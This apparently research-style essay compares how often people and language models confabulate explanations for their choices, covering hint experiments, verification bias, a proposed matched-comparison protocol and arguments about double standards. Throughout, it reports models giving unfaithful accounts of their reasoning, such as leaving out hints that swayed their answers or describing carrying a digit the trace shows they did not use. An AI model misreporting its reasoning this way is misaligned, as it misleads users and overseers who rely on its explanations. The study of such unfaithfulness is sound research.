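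By declining to answer, a model can also affect which of its explanations get tested. With a small reasoning allowance, at least one of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ten responses was classed as "unknown" for 27.1 percent of questions. With a much larger allowance, this fell to 6.5 percent, and the share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. The model now made up reasons for a yes or no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

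### Which models researchers test

Researchers who need access to a model's weights, or have a limited budget, often study small models. This probably makes models in general look worse. In Zaman and Srivastava's tests, at least 80 percent of small models' chains of thought left out the hint, but for two larger models the share fell as low as 65 percent on one set of questions.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain an answer by editing the question so that the answer would change, then checked whether it did. The share of edits that worked rose 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because going from 8 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters would add more than 90 points, which is impossible for a model that already succeeds more than 10% of the time.

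Mayne and colleagues found signs that the trend levels off. Larger Qwen 3 models gave explanations that were more useful for predicting behaviour, and Gemma 3 showed an upward trend, but commercial models showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that size matters little above a modest level of capability. Results from very small models are therefore likely to be too pessimistic, but results from a mid-sized model may not be.

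Developers also replace models faster than researchers publish. Arcuschin and colleagues released their results in March 2025, and the version published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference still covered models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If newer models are more faithful, this delay makes current models look worse than they are. But newer models are not always more faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning was unfaithful on 1.84 percent of pairs, compared with 0.45 percent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

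Tracing methods restrict the evidence further, since Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Prompts that are easy to trace may involve simple computations that are easy to describe. But a simple task such as addition also has a standard explanation that a model can repeat whether or not it describes what the model did.

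Most of these biases probably raise the measured rate of confabulation in both people and models. They may not cancel out, because one group's tests may be further from ordinary use than the other's.

### Checking only the explanations that look suspicious

Selection can also happen inside a study. A thorough check of an explanation may take many reruns or hours of reading, so investigators tend to reserve it for explanations that already look suspicious. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors often order a definitive test only for patients whose first test was abnormal.

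Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Most of those with an abnormal scan then have a biopsy, but few of the others do:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancer found | 50 | 5 |

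Of the 115 patients who had a biopsy, 55 (48 percent) had cancer. This is far too high as an estimate for all 500, because patients with abnormal scans were more likely to have a biopsy.

A correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983 assumes that unchecked patients have cancer as often as checked patients with the same scan result. Under that assumption, 67 of the patients with abnormal scans (100 × 50/75) and 50 of the others (400 × 5/40) would have cancer, a total of 117, or 23 percent of patients. The scan's estimated sensitivity falls from 91 percent (50 of 55) to 57 percent (67 of 117).

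For explanations, the scan could be a quick reading by a language model, and the biopsy a set of reruns with the suspected cause removed. If the quick reading flags a share q of the explanations, and the thorough check finds that a share a of the checked flagged ones and b of the checked unflagged ones are false, the corrected rate is

c = q × a + (1 − q) × b

In the cancer example, this is 0.20 × 0.667 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.23.

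The correction is valid only if the decision to check a case depends on the first result and not on whether the case is really positive. An investigator who also checks unflagged explanations that seem odd would break this rule, because odd explanations are probably false more often than other unflagged ones. The method can account for such reasons if the investigator records them, as *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* explains, but not otherwise.

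*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) recommends choosing unflagged cases at random, which is safer. In the prostate cancer screening study it uses, 221 men had normal results on all three tests, but only one of them had a biopsy, after software spotted something suspicious on his scan. One man can't provide a reliable estimate for the other 220, especially when doctors chose him because he looked unusual rather than at random.

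A random check must also be large enough. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77 percent instead of 57, and the corrected cancer rate 17 percent instead of 23. In Cronin and Vickers's simulations, a study that checked a tenth of its 5,000 patients measured a test's accuracy about as precisely as a study that checked all of its 100 patients.

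Verification bias raises a rate when the investigator divides by the number of explanations checked, as with the 48 percent above. It lowers the rate when the investigator counts only confirmed errors but divides by all explanations, because any errors among the unchecked explanations are missed. Wu's recheck of the "accepted" justifications had this weakness, since it could only reduce the count.

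The same applies to a second experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, on difficult mathematics problems. A language model screened correct solutions for illogical steps, and the researchers read only the solutions it flagged. On one set of problems, they confirmed 14 of 17 flagged cases. They describe their rates as a lower bound. The better reason for doing so is that nobody checked the solutions the model didn't flag. The researchers instead cite their small samples, which can err in either direction.

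### A protocol for a matched comparison

A fair comparison between people and models has to control selection at every stage. It could work like this:

1. **Draw cases from ordinary use.** Collect real questions and decisions that both people and models can handle, such as which of two replies is more helpful, and pick from them at random. Researchers can include extra traps if they record how many they added, so that they can reweight the results.
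2. **Give both groups the same items.** Vary a feature that the item already contains, such as the length of a reply, and include features that turn out to have no effect. Randomly assign people to versions, and run each model on every version several times.
3. **Match memory and instructions.** Either leave the options and the choice in view for both groups or remove them for both. Ask for the explanation at the same point, in the same words, and make it equally acceptable to say "I don't know".
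4. **Fix exclusions in advance.** Decide before collecting data how to treat inattentive people, garbled model outputs and refusals, and report the results both with and without them.
5. **Check a random sample of the explanations that look fine.** Use the same share for both groups, and don't tell the checkers whether a person or a model wrote each explanation.
6. **Report unresolved cases.** Give the lowest and highest possible rates for each group, separately for traps and ordinary cases.
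7. **Test several current models of different sizes.** Publish the procedure and keep some items private, so that others can repeat the test on later models.

Matching memory between people and models will be the hardest part, because people may remember options they can no longer see. Leaving everything in view reduces this difference, but also makes it easier for both to construct a plausible reason from the options instead of recalling the real one.

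Ordinary cases will also leave more explanations unresolved than traps do, because they have no planted cause. With 400 explanations per group and a true rate near 13 percent, sampling error would be only about 3 percentage points in either direction, far less than the uncertainty from a large share of unresolved explanations. Researchers with money for a larger sample would do better to spend it on checking the same explanations more thoroughly.

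## Whether models look worse only because their errors are easier to find

Without a matched comparison, someone could dismiss the high confabulation rates reported for models as a product of better testing. The argument would go like this:

1. Tests detect a larger share of models' false self-explanations than of people's.
2. The usual comparisons don't correct for this.
3. People and models really confabulate at similar rates.
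4. So the apparent gap between them is an artefact of testing.

The conclusion follows, but only because of the claim that the true rates are similar. If they are, any gap in the measured rates must come from something else, and unequal detection is a likely source. But the argument gives no reason to believe that the true rates are similar.

Without that claim, unequal detection only makes the gap between models and people unknown. Suppose tests flag 36 percent of models' explanations and 10 percent of people's, with no false alarms, and that they catch 90 percent of models' confabulations. The true rate for models is then 40 percent. For people it is 20 percent if the tests catch half of their confabulations, 40 percent if they catch a quarter, and 60 percent if they catch a sixth. Models' errors are easier to find in all three cases, but models are worse than people in the first, equally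 bad in the second and better in the third.

Even when tests catch a larger share of models' confabulations than of people's, the measured gap can be smaller than the true one. If models confabulate 80 percent of the time and people 20 percent, and tests catch 60 percent of the models' confabulations and 50 percent of the people's, the measured rates will be 48 and 10 percent. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 38, although the ratio between the rates grows from 4 to 4.8.

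### Whether detection is unequal and uncorrected

Errors in ordinary explanations are probably easier to detect in models than in people, because investigators can rerun a model but not a person. This is a judgement about the methods, not a measured difference.

Some experiments also give researchers equally good evidence about people and models. In a choice blindness experiment, the experimenter knows what each subject chose. Studies that compare stated priorities with choices rely on behaviour alone for both. In those studies, trained models did about as well as people, although the tasks differed in other ways.

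It is easier to accept that comparisons don't correct for differences in how easily human and model errors are found. Wu compares human and model figures without adjusting for this, and so do Plunkett and colleagues.

Models may not consistently do worse than people. In Wu's experiment, people let far more swaps pass than any model did. Both groups did badly when the experimenter had planted or arranged the cause. Nearly all of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied that position mattered, and each model in Eftekharizadeh's experiment failed to credit the expert in over 90 percent of its explanations.

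### The case for similar rates

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, argues that critics of neural networks often judge them against an exaggerated picture of human abilities, based on introspection or tradition instead of evidence. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation". It has also affected research on animals. Some studies compared children sitting on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger through Plexiglas, and ignored the setting's effect on the children's performance.

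He answers the complaint that networks are opaque by citing split-brain patients and choice blindness as evidence that people often construct reasons for their choices after making them. People seem more transparent than networks because they readily give such reasons.

He also points out that a brain can look just as strange as a network when researchers examine it in the same way. To see what a part of a network responds to, researchers can adjust an image until that part is as active as possible. This tends to produce odd hybrids, such as a "pig-snail". When researchers did the same with a neuron in a live monkey, the images were similarly odd.

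This is a good reason not to assume that people explain themselves accurately, but it doesn't show that they are wrong as often as models. Split-brain and choice blindness experiments put people in situations where errors are especially likely. Buckner deliberately leaves language out of his discussion, so his argument would have to be extended to cover chatbots' explanations. Experts can also be too pessimistic about people, as when the decision scientists underestimated how well participants knew their own priorities.

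*Anthropocentric bias* (2024) criticises researchers for treating a language model's failures as proof that it lacks an ability, without giving its successes equal weight as evidence that it has one. The paper suggests that researchers do this to avoid anthropomorphism, the opposite mistake of crediting models with human abilities on too little evidence. It quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's advice that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". For confabulation, this means measuring the true rates in humans and models without presuming that they are similar or different.

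*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes how to make such tests fairer. Performance is what a system does in a test, and competence is the knowledge or capacity behind it. For example, babies drop toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float. Their poor motor control evidently hides some knowledge of gravity.

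Firestone recommends placing human limits on machines, placing machine limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. In one case, image-recognition networks that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle, which no person would normally do. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

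A model's training can similarly limit what it reports about itself. When Macar and colleagues weakened a model's tendency to refuse requests, it detected injected concepts much more often, though it also began to give false alarms.

Fair tests can also confirm a difference. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in case only the vocal tract kept chimpanzees from using language, but he never mastered the grammar. In another study, nine networks learned to judge whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether they were the same. Firestone considers the obvious limits on performance and finds that they don't explain this failure. His method could therefore support either conclusion about confabulation, that models are worse than humans or that they only look worse.

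Giving both groups the same test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The blog post *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that tests designed for people often depend on assumptions that don't hold for AI systems, which may rely on memorised text or shortcuts. For example, a model might describe a strategy correctly because its training text described it that way.

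A confabulation rate also measures performance, not competence. If a model gives a user a false reason for its answer, that counts as a confabulation even if the model could have explained the answer correctly under another prompt. That ability would be worth knowing about, since a better question might get a better answer, but it wouldn't lower the rate for the usual question.

### The case against similar rates

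Models might really be worse at explaining themselves, because they learn how to do it largely from text about people. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, describe current models' self-reports as "spurious" and attribute them to influences such as imitation of human writing, training on human feedback and explicit instructions. They are discussing statements such as "I am in pain", but the same could apply to a model's statement that it carried the one when adding two numbers.

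Training on human feedback could also teach models to give plausible explanations at the expense of accuracy, if raters prefer them. Buckner describes a system that explained a network's moves in the video game Frogger using reasons that human players had given in similar situations. People preferred these explanations to ones that were closer to the real causes. He compares this to the way people rationalise their own actions.

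An explanation borrowed from common knowledge is also more likely to be true of a person than of a model. Someone who says they carried the one when adding 36 and 59 is probably right, even if they are only repeating what they learned at school, because many people add that way. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same explanation, but the trace of its computation showed no carrying. If people and models both relied only on common beliefs about how people think, people would be right more often wherever models work differently. The difference would shrink if training on human text had also taught models to make decisions the way people do.

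Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI*, proposes that a statement about oneself should be treated as evidence for what it says only if it refers to the speaker and is causally connected to the state it reports. She says human speakers usually meet both conditions without anyone having to check.

Šekrst examined what two families of small models said about themselves, using versions saved at 66 points during initial training and, for one family, at later stages too. When asked to write its own diary, one model described a typical human day, so its "I" apparently didn't refer to the model. Standard denials of being conscious were almost absent from the text used in initial training but common in the much smaller set of example conversations used later. The trained models' answers also depended heavily on the wording and format of the prompt. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness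 is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and she says her data don't settle anything about much larger ones. Her causal condition is close to what we have called grounding, and larger models show some evidence of it. Atkinson and colleagues found that one model's choices and reports relied on some of the same parts of the network, and Guo and colleagues found that a model's explanations often followed changes in its behaviour.

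People may also meet the causal condition less reliably than Šekrst suggests. It is plausible that pain normally causes people to say "I am in pain". But Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices from shared beliefs about causes rather than by observing how they chose. If they were right, people often fail the causal condition when they explain their choices.

A statement can fail the condition and still be true, so the argument concerns how much weight an explanation deserves as evidence and doesn't establish how often explanations are wrong.

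Perez and Long think models could learn to report on themselves better. They propose training models on many questions about themselves that have known answers, then testing whether the ability extends to new kinds of question. They would also look for internal states that support the reports. Plunkett and colleagues have since shown that training on correct reports can improve accuracy, even for preferences the training didn't cover. The true rate of confabulation probably depends on how a model is trained, so it could be similar to people's for one model and much higher for another.

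### Demanding more of models than of people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They argue that both kinds of decision need only practical reasons as justification. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a system's behaviour as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and goals. On this view, "it refused the loan because the applicant's income was too low" usually explains a decision better than an account of the network's weights.

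In an article for the British Psychological Society, Emma Young (2022) describes a similar argument by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. Judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision, yet many people want algorithms to explain theirs. Bonezzi's team thinks this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

If models' errors are easier to find, that might explain why models seem less trustworthy to the public. It doesn't explain a difference in measured confabulation rates unless investigators also use a double standard, such as checking a model's explanation against its circuits but a person's only against their behaviour. Hint experiments don't have this problem. If a model's answer depends on an expert's opinion and the model says the opinion made no difference, its explanation is wrong about its practical reasons, not just its circuits.

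In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks Zerilli and colleagues' argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want them to be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise, with good reason. A model and a loan officer might be equally opaque today, but perhaps only the model can feasibly be made more transparent.

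Developers also choose how a system works, so they are more responsible for its errors than anyone is for the wiring of a colleague's brain. To prevent a failure, they sometimes need to look beyond the system's reasons for acting. After a Boeing 737 Max crashed on Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people, engineers needed to know that its control system relied heavily on a single sensor, which had malfunctioned. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down would not have been enough to prevent another crash.

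These are reasons to require more checking of models, but not to score a model's explanation more harshly than a person's when comparing error rates.

Another argument for a higher standard does concern the true rate of confabulation. Some networks may rely on combinations of features that correspond to no human concept, in which case explanations that cite ordinary beliefs and reasons might always be inaccurate. But individual neurons in a brain may not correspond to human concepts either, and people can still truthfully say that rent mattered more to them than size. A model's explanation that an expert's opinion changed its answer could likewise be accurate, even if nobody could describe the intermediate steps.

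### How better access can favour models

Better access also lets investigators confirm true explanations. When researchers suppressed a model's features for preeclampsia, its recommendation changed, which supported the reason it had given. Nobody could run that test on a doctor who gave the same reason. The doctor's explanation would probably be neither confirmed nor refuted, and readers would have to judge it by their general opinion of people. They might accept it if they trust doctors, or suspect that the doctor had made it up if they had just read Nisbett and Wilson.

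Readers overestimate the accuracy of people's explanations if they give the benefit of the doubt to those that haven't been shown to be true or false, and underestimate it if they generalise from the best-known human experiments, because researchers designed many of them to expose errors.

### Error rates and correctability

Which group confabulates more is a separate question from whose explanations to rely on. Suppose a person and a model each give 40 false explanations out of 100. Tests catch 10 of the person's and 36 of the model's, with no false alarms, and a user discards every explanation that fails:

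| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| False explanations before checking | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Caught and discarded | 10 | 36 |
| Explanations left | 90 | 64 |
| **False among those left** | **30 (33%)** | **4 (6%)** |

The model has the higher measured rate, but after checking, its remaining explanations are much more reliable. If c is the true rate and there are no false alarms, the share of false explanations among those that pass is

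c × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − c × sensitivity)

Even if a model confabulated 83 percent of the time, only a third of the explanations left after checking would be false, the same share as for the person. But the tests would reject three-quarters of its explanations, so the model might not be very useful.

The advantage also disappears if nobody runs the tests. Someone who asks a chatbot one question and reads one explanation faces the full 40 percent risk. They could ask again with a suspected influence removed, but they would have to think of the right influence and make the effort.

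Finding a false explanation can also lead to a better decision. Suppose the hiring panel's adviser is a model with the same hidden bias against Arya. The panel could swap the names and photographs on the two applications and rerun the model many times. If the recommendation followed them, the panel could disregard it or remove those details. Removing them would help with a human adviser too, but the panel would find it harder to discover the bias.

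Developers can retrain the model, which could correct the problem for everyone who uses it. But if they train it to pass one particular test, it may keep making the errors that the test misses. The measured confabulation rate would then fall partly because the test had become less sensitive.

The value of an explanation also depends on what someone wants it for. Buckner distinguishes explaining what caused a decision from justifying the decision as correct. The schoolbook method justifies the answer that 36 and 59 make 95, and anyone can use it to check the sum. But it is a poor guide to which sums the model will get wrong, because the model apparently didn't use it.
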